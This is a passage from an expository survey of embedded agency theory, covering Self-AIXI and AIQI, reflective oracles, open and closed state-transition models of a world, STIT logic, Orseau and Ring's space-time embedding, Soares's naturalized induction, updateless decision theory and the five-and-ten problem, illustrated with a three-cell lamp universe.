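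Wyeth also shows that with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures dominate each other. Without an oracle, J's percept forecasts do not dominate ξ's. With the oracle, the two agents can therefore represent the same forecasts and differ only in their starting weights. For example, Self-AIXI's environments include a machine that reads the agent's move and repeats it, which gives the same forecasts as a copy of the agent would. Self-AIXI could so cooperate too, but it would act as though its move caused the other player's. The starting weights can still decide what an agent does in a single encounter with a copy.

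Wyeth proposed a theorem to show that self-trust is enough for good planning. Under the theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment would be nearly optimal if it gave enough weight to the true hypothesis about its environment and its own policy. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

Sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent of its weight to the hypothesis that it stays on the shore, and 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it jumps and sinks. Conditioning on a jump leaves only the second hypothesis, in which it sinks, so the agent values jumping at 0 and staying at 0.6. It therefore stays, which makes the first hypothesis true. The agent knows its own policy almost perfectly, but its forecast for jumping comes entirely from the remaining 1 per cent, so raising the 99 per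 cent to 99.99 would not change the forecast or the choice. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

### Predicting returns instead of percepts

In 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* repaired the convergence result for Self-AIXI by making the agent take a random action at a small fixed rate. With two actions and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent on the shore will jump at random about once in 2,000 steps. If the crossing comes up repeatedly, the agent will learn what it does in the water. It then approaches optimal performance to within a margin that depends on the exploration rate, and the proof no longer needs the "sensible off-policy" assumption. However, random actions are risky because the agent will also sometimes sink at random.

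The same work introduces AIQI, which predicts the return from each action without modeling its environment. The return is the total of later rewards, with less weight on distant ones. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and occasionally a random one. As its predictions improve, it makes better choices, which change the returns it has to predict.

If a return covers 66 steps, AIQI can't compute the return of its latest action for another 65 steps. It therefore inserts past returns into its history only at regular intervals, far enough apart that each one can be computed before the next prediction. Suppose each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the agent should come within 0.1 of the best possible return on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem then allows random actions at a rate of up to 1 in 1,000. The returns cover 66 steps, are rounded to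 one of 1,000 levels, and are inserted every 104 steps.

With settings like these, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within the chosen margin in every environment of its class. Its hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own returns, which depends on AIQI's policy. AIQI therefore again needs something like a reflective oracle, unlike AIXI in a computable environment.

An agent can thus learn to act well without learning what its actions do to the world. AIQI might correctly predict a return of 0.8 for pressing the lamp's switch without predicting whether the lamp will light. Its predictions also depend on the policy that produced the history. If AIQI learned from records of people who jumped in and then sank half the time, it would value jumping at 0.5. AIXI could learn from the same records that swimming leads to the island, and would plan to jump and swim.

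### Unlimited computation

All of these agents need unlimited computing power. A program can approximate some reflective oracles, but there is no computable limit on how long the approximation takes to become accurate. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how an agent should use limited computing power. For example, real agents need to decide when to use a calculator or a notepad, but an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for either.

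A real agent is also smaller than its world, so it presumably cannot compute everything that happens in it. Wyeth warns that a theory of agents with unlimited computing power may describe nothing, because no such agent can exist in a world with limited computation. We could instead study what happens as computing power grows, but the answer might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than the rest of its world's.

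Agents that model one another also have to share an oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers about the same machine, so agents with different oracles might not predict each other correctly. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for separate players, but more reasonable for one agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings, and perhaps for members of a common culture. The true environment does not have to use the oracle, as long as it is in the class, which contains every computable environment.

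## A universe as a state-transition function

A state-transition function T describes the world itself. Each of its states is a complete description of the world at one moment, including the parts nobody perceives, such as an unseen wire behind a wall. The universal joint model J represents such a wire only through programs that happen to simulate one.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* labels the symbols in its universes as actions or percepts of one "ego-agent", but the states of a world have no such labels. The open form T(s,c) takes the agents' choices as a separate input, while the closed form T(s) includes them in the state.

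### Choices as an input

In the open form, the history of the world is s₀c₀s₁c₁s₂…, where cₜ lists every agent's choice at step t and sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, cₜ). A location rule extracts each agent's percepts from the states. An agent's effect is the difference between two histories that differ in that agent's choice.

Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs. At each step, a person at each switch presses it or waits, and the lamp changes if exactly one of them presses. If the lamp is dark now, its next state is:

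| | Downstairs presses | Downstairs waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstairs presses** | dark | lit |
| **Upstairs waits** | lit | dark |

Pressing upstairs always reverses the result, but it lights the lamp only if the person downstairs waits. So to state the effect of one choice, we have to hold the other fixed, which we can do because T has an entry for every combination.

Game theorists represent the same object as an extensive-form game, which is the tree we get by following T from a starting state through every possible choice. A player moves at each node, and each path from the root is a complete history. If two players move at once, we put one player's move first in the tree and group the nodes that the second player cannot tell apart.

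Computer scientists use the open form to check the designs of systems with several interacting parts. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines a concurrent game structure, in which every player chooses a move at each step and the moves together determine the next state. A strategy gives a player's move after any finite sequence of states, so it is a policy for a player who sees the whole state. The logic has formulas for what a group of players can guarantee whatever the others do. On the staircase, the two people together can guarantee that the lamp is lit at the next step, but neither can guarantee it alone.

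The set of possible histories does not determine what each player can guarantee. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a process can change a variable x from false to true, while its surroundings set another variable, y, at every step. In the first version, the surroundings' choice of y cannot depend on what the process does to x in that step. In the second, the surroundings can also make y copy the new value of x. Both versions allow exactly the same sequences of states, but only the second gives the surroundings a strategy that keeps x and y equal forever.

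Philosophers of action have a related theory called STIT, for "seeing to it that". It uses a tree of moments that branches towards the future. Each agent's possible choices at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into groups, and choosing restricts the future to one group. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) gives Brian Chellas's basic definition, in which an agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every history that agrees with the agent's choice. The deliberative version also requires that it be false in some other history through that moment, which excludes inevitable events such as a sunrise.

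By this definition, a person who presses upstairs while the other waits does not see to it that the lamp is lit, because the lamp would have stayed dark if both had pressed. But with the other person's choice held fixed, the lamp is lit only because of the press. STIT can leave out such effects because it counts only what a choice guarantees, whatever others do.

*Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) notes another standard assumption, the independence of agents, which means that any choice open to one agent is compatible with any choice open to the others. An open transition function usually includes the same assumption, which is doubtful when the agents are copies of the same program. Two copies of a deterministic program never choose differently when they receive the same input, but T(s,c) still has entries for the cases where one cooperates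 and the other defects.

These theories are close enough to share models. *Embedding ATL in STIT Logic* proves that a translation from Alur and colleagues' logic into STIT is correct, and *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) interprets a temporal version of STIT directly on game structures.

The open form is also linked to Pearl's do-operator. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) build a game structure from a structural causal model by treating some of its variables as agents. Each transition sets those agents' variables by intervention and leaves the equations for the surroundings unchanged. In their example, a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, a detector signals it, and a driving assistant brakes. The driver and the detector move first and the assistant second, so the structure has 13 states,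 with one at the start, four after the first move and eight after the second. If the detector's move is "no signal" and the others behave as the causal model prescribes, the car crashes. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that when a group's actions caused an outcome, the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided the other agents act as the model prescribes.

### Two machines that step together

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are Turing machines that take turns, and each stops while the other computes. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, point out that such an agent can't tell whether the environment took a second or a billion years to compute a percept. They replace the Turing machines with two finite machines that step at the same time. Each has an open transition function, which takes the other machine's last output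 as input. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a decision, it produces preliminary output meanwhile, and the environment reacts to that output.

The states of the agent and the environment together determine the next pair of states, although neither machine's state alone determines what it does next. Two open functions connected in this way make a closed one. If the agent has four states and the environment has five, there are 20 pairs, so the whole system must return to an earlier pair within 20 steps and repeat from there. The boundary between agent and environment remains because we still know which half of each pair belongs to the agent, but closed functions in general need not come with such a division.

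### A universe of three cells

A small closed universe has three cells, a memory m, a switch s and a lamp l, and each is 0 or 1. (In these rules, s is the switch, not the whole state.) At every step the cells change together:

m′ = 1 − l, s′ = m, l′ = s.

One can read these rules as a story about someone who wants to reverse the lamp. The memory stores the decision, the switch moves one step later, and the lamp responds one step after that. From (0,0,0), the universe repeats every six steps:

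| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A predictor that receives only the lamp's stream, 000111000111…, can learn that each symbol is the opposite of the one three steps earlier. This rule follows from the laws, since any change takes three steps to travel around the loop. It holds for all eight starting states, including (0,1,0), which produces the stream 010101….

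The predictor will make no more mistakes, but its rule does not include the memory or the switch. A universe where a six-step clock drives the lamp and the switch is not connected to anything would produce the same stream, so the forecast cannot show whether the switch controls the lamp.

A record of all three cells would not settle this either. If the lamp's rule were instead "take the value that at least two of the three cells have now", the universe would still go through the same six states in the same order from (0,0,0). The two rules differ only at (0,1,0) and (1,0,1), which never occur in this history. The transition function contains more information than the history because it covers all eight states. Applying that information to the switch requires asking what would have happened if the switch had been different, and the closed form includes no operation for that.

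In the closed universe, the choice to turn the lamp on is just the fact that the memory holds 1 at step 1, and calling this fact a choice is an interpretation. Such an interpretation is harder to find in a larger universe. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) uses cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules, such as the Game of Life) to model a world without a separate mind. According to the paper, which shows one state of such a world, it is very unclear which agents the state contains and what they prefer.

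*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), a thesis on the same kind of universe, starts from the problem that laws determining everything that happens may seem to leave nothing for an agent to do. It looks for definitions of acting and perceiving that apply inside such a universe. This first requires a way to decide which groups of cells count as one thing, so the thesis proposes a measure of how strongly the parts of a pattern belong together. It does not define what it means to pursue a goal.

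### Opening one rule

We can open the three-cell universe by replacing the memory's rule with m′ = c, where c is a choice of 0 or 1 from outside. The transition function becomes T((m,s,l), c) = (c, m, s), so each choice reaches the lamp three steps later. If the agent always chooses 1 − l, we get the closed universe back. Suppose it chooses 0 at step 0 instead:

| Choices | Lamp at steps 0 to 9 |
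|---|---|
| 1 − l at every step | 0001110001 |
| 0 at step 0, then the same choices as in the first row | 0000110001 |
| 0 at step 0, then 1 − l at every later step | 0000111000 |

The second history differs from the first only at step 3. The third differs from the first at step 3 and every third step after that, because the cycle now runs one step late. The same changed choice causes both differences, but the size of its effect depends on whether we hold the agent's later choices or its policy fixed. We can do either with T(s,c).

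In STIT terms, an agent that chooses 1 at step 0 sees to it that the lamp will be lit at step 3. It does not deliberatively see to it that the lamp is dark at steps 1 and 2, because the cells had already determined that.

### What a prior has to weigh

A universal prior over such universes weighs the laws, the initial state and the location rule, as it did for the camera in the Game of Life. In the open form, it must also account for the choices, and there are three ways to do this:

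| Treatment of the choices | Bits added to the hypothesis | Forecast of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| They come from outside, as in ξ | none | none |
| The hypothesis lists them | 1 for each binary choice | 1/2 for each option |
| A policy produces them | the length of the policy | whatever the policy implies |

Suppose the open laws, the initial state and the rule "read the lamp" take 40 bits together, and the policy "choose 1 − l" takes another 10. The first three lamp symbols follow from the initial state, and each later symbol reveals one choice. After 13 symbols, a hypothesis that lists the choices needs 10 bits for them, so it has the same weight as the hypothesis with the policy. After 16 symbols, the list takes 13 bits, and the hypothesis with the policy has 8 times the weight. If we count only these two hypotheses, the probability of the correct next symbol is (8 × 1 + 1 × 1/2)/9,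 or about 0.94.

If no short policy fits an agent's choices, listing them remains the better description. Listing the choices of three agents takes three bits per step if each choice is binary. If two such agents always choose alike, one list is enough for both, so the hypothesis that they are copies gains a factor of two at every step over a hypothesis that lists their choices separately.

A hypothesis can list the agent's choices at one bit each or compute them from a policy. If every hypothesis lists them, all give tonight's choice a probability of 1/2. Observing the choice then shifts no weight between hypotheses, so conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening. When some hypotheses contain policies, the two results can differ, as they did for the presser who nearly always followed the timer's dial. A universal prior includes both kinds of hypothesis, and those with policies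 outweigh the others once the agent's past choices become predictable.

In the closed form, the policy "choose 1 − l" becomes one of the laws, m′ = 1 − l, and a list of choices becomes part of the initial state, like a tape from which the memory reads the next symbol at each step. The length of the description hardly changes, and the three cells go through exactly the same states. No percept can therefore be evidence for "an agent with this policy chose" over "the laws produced this". The two descriptions differ in which rule we are prepared to replace when we ask about an effect.

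A prior also needs a range of possible laws, and a law that describes the past simply may still be wrong about untried states. The lamp rule "copy the switch" is probably shorter than "take the majority of three cells". If it is 5 bits shorter, it has 32 times the weight. As with the distant glider, more steps of the same cycle will never change those odds.

### From a separate agent to a piece of the world

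In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) move an agent into its environment in stages. They begin with a self-modifying agent with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per turn. Each turn, the agent outputs an action and the program it will run next. The environment receives only the action, so it cannot alter the program.

At the next stage, called space embedding, the agent's program and memory are in the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one that will run, which may differ because of radiation, repairs or an upgrade. Separate channels for actions and percepts are unnecessary, since the environment can read and write both in the agent's memory. But an outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the program and delivers each result immediately.

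Space-time embedding removes the outside device, and the environment computes the agent along with everything else. Let πₜ now stand for the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, including its program. The value of the contents so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here ρ gives the probability of the next contents, u is the utility, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The only maximum in this formula is over the initial contents π₁, which have a length limit in bits, whereas AIXI's formula has maxima over future actions. After the first step, the laws of the world determine how the agent changes and how much computing it can do.

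For example, suppose the designer of the three-cell universe may set only the memory, the other cells start at 0, and the utility is the number of steps from 0 to 4 at which the lamp is lit. Starting the memory at 0 gives the lamp sequence 00011, and starting it at 1 gives 00111. The designer should therefore set it to 1, which lights the lamp for three steps instead of two. This compares two starting states of the same closed universe, so nobody has to interrupt its laws.

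Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life. The designer fills in a square of cells, say 100 by 100 for a limit of 10,000 bits, and the surrounding cells may be in any state. The agent has a "heart", a pattern somewhere in the square, and the utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact. Gliders from outside can destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to contain something that detects and avoids gliders. The agent may drift away from its original cells, so πₜ is best understood as the part of the world that the utility function depends on, which could be the entire grid.

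Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". Even this conclusion is provisional, because the programmers are also part of the world, and earlier states produced them. Someone outside the model can use the formula to rank initial programs, but it doesn't specify what a running program should do next.

It also avoids the problem of an agent that reasons about its own reasoning. The formula computes how well each program would do and selects the best, whether or not that program contains a theory of itself. Anyone who has to design the program still faces this problem. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future versions as ordinary parts of the world. In their logical model, one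 simple approach lets an agent put off an important task forever, for example by proving every day that tomorrow's version will do it.

### Soares's two problems

Orseau and Ring admit that they have little insight into ρ, the distribution that describes the universe we live in. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that their definition requires ρ to already contain our beliefs about the world, so it explains little about how an agent should form those beliefs. He uses the term "naturalized induction" for the problem of learning about a universe that contains and computes the learner.

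Solomonoff's original problem has a precise statement because it specifies the possible environments, a score for predictions and a distribution over the environments. Soares finds all three difficult to specify for an embedded learner:

- The environments should be ones that contain the learner's algorithm, but there is no accepted definition of what it means for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm. They should also include the real world, even if physics turns out to be very different from present theories.
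- A score based on correct forecasts leaves open whether the learner should gain by building better sensors, or by changing the world to make it easier to predict.
- The distribution should favour simple worlds, but it is hard to define simplicity over "possible realities" without first settling what they are.

Solomonoff induction limited to finite computing power still cannot model a world that contains it. Suppose a predictor runs all 1,024 programs of 10 bits for up to a million steps each per turn. This takes about a billion steps per turn, so any world that contains the predictor must perform at least that many. Each of its hypotheses performs at most a million, so it assigns probability zero to its own existence. An embedded learner therefore has to reason about worlds it cannot simulate in full.

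Soares's second problem is to act well from inside such a world. He illustrates it with the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long computation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. In Hutter's framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so it must respond the same way to any two programs that output "crack the box", even if one of them overheated while working out how. Soares concludes that no pairing of an agent and an environment in that framework represents the game.

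Wyeth does not think this is a good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it can learn how they affect temperature, just as it learns the effects of other actions. If it does not control the computations, the test is somewhat unfair, but it would still learn from similar situations to predict that it will heat up. What it can learn depends on where we draw the boundary around the agent.

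An example with an open transition function shows the effect of moving that boundary. Suppose each step of computing raises the temperature by one degree, each step of rest lowers it by one, and the prizes are destroyed at three degrees above the starting temperature. Cracking the box takes five steps of computing. If "compute" and "rest" are among the choices in T(s,c), the agent can compute twice, then alternate between resting and computing until it has done five computing steps. This takes eight steps, and the temperature never rises more than two degrees above the start. But working out this schedule also takes computation, which produces heat. If we count that computation among the choices, we need another computation to choose it. At some point, a computation has to run simply because of the hardware's state, as in the closed form.

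Wyeth proposes a version in which overheating disrupts the agent's own decisions. AIXI would then fail for the same reason as in the radioactive room.

Soares raises a further difficulty about goals, similar to the problem of finding gliders in a universe with physics like ours. Suppose we want an agent to make diamonds, and we measure its success by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. We first have to find what represents carbon atoms in the agent's hypothesis. A state-transition model has the same difficulty whenever its cells or fields are not the objects the goal is about.

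### A world that is not a function of the action

*Embedded Agency* uses two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, like the player in Wyeth and Hutter's analogy for AIXI. He can hold every possible game in his mind, compare what each sequence of button presses would do, and choose the best sequence. Emmy acts in the real world. Her environment contains her, and her choice of action is another fact about it.

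In the notation used here, Alexei has T(s,c) and can vary c. A closed universe also has a function, but its input is the whole state, which already contains Emmy's deliberation. To get a function from her actions to outcomes, Emmy would have to identify the part of the state that is her choice and decide what else to change along with it. *Embedded Agency* describes this as having to optimise an environment that is "not of type function". The laws may well be a function, but Emmy isn't given one that takes her action as its input.

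Emmy is also a small part of her world, so its true transition function may be missing from her hypotheses. Writing the world as T(s) doesn't help, because the world's complete state doesn't fit inside her.

### Whether a closed model says enough

Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's last stage seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. But they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

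The value formula supports this complaint. For any initial program within the length limit, however foolish, there is a universe that preserves the heart if the agent's initial cells contain exactly that program and destroys the heart otherwise. If ρ describes this universe, that program is optimal. Orseau and Ring use a similar construction to show that once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in every environment. The formula therefore rules out no behaviour until someone specifies ρ. AIXI's performance also depends on its prior, but once the prior is fixed, its formula at least gives an action after every history.

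A closed model can do more if its laws have some structure. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with a closed transition function. It then assumes that the laws can run any program, and that each cell's next value depends on finitely many cells, by the same rule everywhere. The Game of Life satisfies both assumptions.

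In such a universe, a finite region of cells can act as an agent, with some cells for input, some for output and others for its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent behaves like a policy with memory if its input cells are exactly the ones through which the rest of the world influences its internal state over some number of steps. They also prove that, under this condition, its surroundings behave like a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a world whose state the agent sees only in part. The open form, which treats the agent and its environment as separate, can therefore be derived from the closed form, which describes the whole universe with one state-transition function.

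For a square of 100 by 100 cells in the Game of Life, the next state depends on the square itself and the 404 cells around it. The state after two steps depends on the square and the 816 cells around it. Anything that affects the agent, from an ordinary signal to a glider about to destroy it, must pass through these surrounding cells. The laws therefore determine the agent's boundary, although someone still has to pick the square. The theorem applies to a fixed set of cells, so it does not locate an agent that drifts away, as Orseau and Ring's agent might.

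Locality and finite size also affect learning. Lewandowski and colleagues define "interactivity", which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and show that an agent seeking interactivity must never stop learning. Their experiments used ordinary neural networks, not patterns in a cellular automaton. Deep nonlinear networks did poorly at sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks, whose layers only add and rescale their inputs, sustained more of it as they grew.

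Zimmermann and colleagues had already seen an effect of capacity in a preliminary simulation of their paired machines. They tested 100,000 random agents of each size in 500 random environments with five states each, and measured how far each agent fell short of the best score in its worst environment. The smallest shortfall decreased as the number of agent states increased, but each additional state helped less.

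These results answer part of Wyeth and Hutter's objection by showing that assumptions about laws and size can produce theorems about agents in a closed universe. They are not yet a theory of acting well, because interactivity rewards complex, learnable behaviour whether or not it achieves anything else. An agent in the Game of Life whose only goal was to protect its heart might do best to build a thick wall and then repeat the same few states forever, which interactivity would not reward.

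## What it means to choose otherwise inside a fixed history

From the starting state (0,0,0), the three-cell universe has only one history. The switch is 1 at step 2, and the lamp lights at step 3. To find out what the switch contributed, we have to ask what would have happened if it had been 0 at step 2. But the starting state and the laws (m′ = 1 − l, s′ = m, l′ = s) imply that it was 1. Any answer therefore has to change the starting state or break the laws somewhere, and different changes give different answers.

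### Three ways to move the switch

| What we change | Lamp at steps 0 to 9 | Lit steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0001110001 | 4 |
| Overwrite the switch with 0 at step 2 | 0000111000 | 3 |
| Start from (0,0,1) | 1000111000 | 4 |
| Replace the memory's rule with m′ = l | 0000000000 | 0 |

Overwriting the switch is an intervention, the do-operator applied to one cell at one step. We keep the history up to step 2, replace the switch's 1 with a 0, and apply the laws from there. The edited state is (1,0,0), the same as the state at step 1, so everything afterwards happens one step late. The edited history breaks the law s′ = m once, because the memory held 1 at step 1 and the switch should have copied it.

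Starting from (0,0,1) breaks no law. For the switch to be 0 at step 2, the lamp must have been lit at the start, because the switch at step 2 copies the memory at step 1, which is the opposite of the lamp at step 0. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because we reason back from the changed event to an earlier cause. Four of the eight starting states have the lamp lit, and (0,0,1) is the closest to the real one. Starting from (0,1,1) would also put the switch at 0 at step 2, but the lamp would then be dark at step 4 and lit at step 5.

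A backtracking answer therefore needs a way to choose among pasts. Conditioning does this by weighing all the pasts that fit. If the eight starting states are equally likely, then conditional on the switch being at 0 at step 2, the lamp was certainly lit at step 0 and has an even chance of being lit at step 4.

Replacing the memory's rule with m′ = l is a choice of policy, or of the computation the agent runs. The new rule applies at every step, so all three cells stay at 0 and the lamp never lights.

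Suppose an agent values every lit step equally. With the switch at 0, the agent loses one lit step if we overwrite the cell, none if we backtrack, and all four if we change the rule. We can do all three calculations with the transition function, but it doesn't determine which one to use. An engineer who worries about a loose contact at step 2 should overwrite the cell. A detective who finds the switch at 0 and wants to know how the lamp began should backtrack. An agent deciding how to respond to a dark lamp should change the rule, because unless it can also read a clock, it will respond the same way every time the lamp is dark.

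### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai built a decision theory, now called updateless decision theory (UDT), around the choice of a computation. *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post *Towards a New Decision Theory* to August 2009, before the theory had that name. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts it with causal decision theory, whose agent is missing from its own model of the world. The causal agent treats its decision as "magic", with no prior causes. Similarly, nothing in the history set the overwritten switch to 0.

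In Dai's design, an agent's algorithm S contains a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, each of which might be the universe. It also contains a utility function on their execution histories E₁, E₂, …, meaning everything that happens as each program runs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, adds a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and the histories that each program might produce as far as the algorithm or its writers know. When S receives an input, it considers each output Y in turn and calculates

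Σ over E of P_Y(E) · U(E).

Here E is a list of histories, one for each program, and P_Y(E) is the probability of those histories if S outputs Y on this input. S returns the output with the highest total.

We can turn the three-cell universe into a world program by letting S supply the memory's rule, so that m′ = S(l). S reads the lamp and returns 0 or 1, which leaves four possible policies:

| Output when the lamp is dark | Output when the lamp is lit | Lamp at steps 0 to 9 | Lit steps |
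|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0000000000 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0000000000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0001110001 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0001111111 | 7 |

An agent that values lit steps should always return 1. Every row is a complete history in which the cells follow the program throughout. But S is a definite algorithm, so only one row can be true of it. The other rows describe what would follow from a false statement about S.

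A world program may run S in several places, and a different output from S then changes what happens in all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the agent compares a history in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and it cooperates.

Dai later revised the theory so that S chooses a whole map from inputs to outputs, which can help in the staircase lamp example. Suppose two copies of S stand at the switches, one with the input "upstairs" and the other with the input "downstairs", and the lamp lights only if exactly one of them presses. The best output for "upstairs" depends on the output for "downstairs", so a copy that considers only its own input has to guess the other output. If S compares all four maps, it finds two that light the lamp. Both copies run the same algorithm, so they choose the same one of these two maps, and exactly one copy presses.

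The theory is "updateless" because S doesn't use its input to discard histories before it chooses. Wyeth's *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* discusses a game with a perfect predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 on tails. A policy of refusing is worth $500 on average, and a policy of accepting $5. A UDT agent therefore refuses the $10 even after it has seen tails. Refusing gains it nothing in its actual history, and makes sense only as part of a policy that also covers heads.

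An agent that knew about the game before the toss and could rewrite itself would make itself refuse. Defenders of UDT ask why we should build agents that update if such agents would choose to stop. Wyeth accepts that a capable agent would want to stop updating for future decisions, but sees no strong reason for it to undo the updates it has already made. A UDT agent with a universal prior could give up real benefits for the sake of universes that its designers already know are not ours. Wyeth would build agents that keep updating at least until they know more than their designers, and advises people who want to adopt UDT to start from their present beliefs. The dispute continues, and *Coherent Care*, a recent defence of UDT's appeal, does not argue that UDT is the perfect decision theory.

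### Does this tell an agent where it is?

The program m′ = S(l) marks where the agent's algorithm runs. A program for a physical universe would contain only cells or particles, and the agent would have to work out which of them carry out its algorithm. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute regarded this problem as a central part of naturalized induction, and expected the solution to need "bridge hypotheses" that link an agent's computations to physical states. In an online discussion with two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, Dai suggested that UDT had already solved it.

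Dai argued that facts of logic have consequences for physical objects. From Fermat's Last Theorem, we can predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. An agent's decision is also a logical fact, about what a certain algorithm outputs, so the agent can work out its consequences in the same way. The agent may be unsure whether some machine runs its algorithm, just as we may be unsure whether a machine is searching for counterexamples to Fermat. If it can reason about whether a machine is running such a search, it needs no extra rule to reason about whether a machine is running its own algorithm.

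Another participant applied this to the anvil, arguing that if a UDT agent considered dropping an anvil on its computer, it would find that much less of the world would depend on its outputs afterwards. It would usually rate that outcome as bad, whereas critics expected AIXI not to recognize the loss.

Yudkowsky agreed that UDT might settle one aspect of the problem. But UDT did not supply the prior over universes or explain how an agent should identify the processes equivalent to its own. Adding a fourth cell to the three-cell universe shows how hard that identification can be. Suppose a night-light follows the rule n′ = 1 − l, so that it comes on one step after the lamp is dark. The night-light and the memory then compute the same function of the lamp. The laws describe both cells completely, but they do not determine whether the night-light should also stay off when the agent considers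 what would happen if its algorithm returned 0 for a dark lamp. If the agent counts the night-light as an instance of its algorithm, it will think it controls the night-light, even though that is an ordinary household device.

They also disagreed about the agent's senses. Dai thought that a fixed component could convert sensory data into a digital input for UDT. Yudkowsky asked what would happen when someone added a new sensor, and preferred an agent that could learn to treat any event in its memory as an observation. In reply to the wider list of difficulties, Dai said that reducing a problem to one we have to solve anyway counts as solving it. Bensinger thought that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or teaches us something about the original. He added that it would be extremely good news if UDT worked, but that he and several others did not understand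 it well enough to judge.

Dai agreed that the prior over universes was unsolved. But his argument shows that an agent needs no separate kind of hypothesis for its own choices if it can reason about the consequences of its algorithm's outputs. The night-light example shows that the agent still needs a standard for when two processes run the same algorithm.

### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning about the consequences of one's own output is difficult. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, it cannot calculate the value of taking the $10 by conditioning on that action, because it would have to divide 0 by 0, as with the switch setting that the presser never used.

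An agent that uses proofs can do worse. Suppose it knows its own code and the code of its universe, which outputs whatever amount the agent takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to x dollars, that taking the $10 leads to y dollars, and that x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

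The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if we can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", we can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, since 5 is greater than 0.
2. The first half of P is then true because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false first part is true.
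3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem P is provable.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and more reasoning would not change its choice. The statement about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10.

The default makes this agent easy to mislead, but a different search can help. If the agent accepts any proof about the two amounts and checks short proofs first, it will quickly prove that choosing $10 yields $10 and choose correctly. But as the universe becomes more complicated, the proofs that lead to the right choice get longer, while the misleading ones hardly change in length. So the agent may find a misleading proof first in a universe that gives the same results but is harder to predict.

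UDT faces the same difficulty, because it also requires working out what would follow if an algorithm returned something that it does not return. In the four-policy table, we could avoid this by treating S as a blank and filling it in four ways. An agent that knows the code of S and has to find where its universe depends on S cannot treat S as a blank. *Embedded Agency* concludes that we need an account of logically impossible alternatives, which most theories of counterfactuals do not provide.

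### When an action is almost impossible

One response is that no real agent is certain what it will do. A universal mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, which is why the presser's record earlier did not lead to division by zero. Wyeth points out that this remains true even if self-reflective AIXI reads its own source code.

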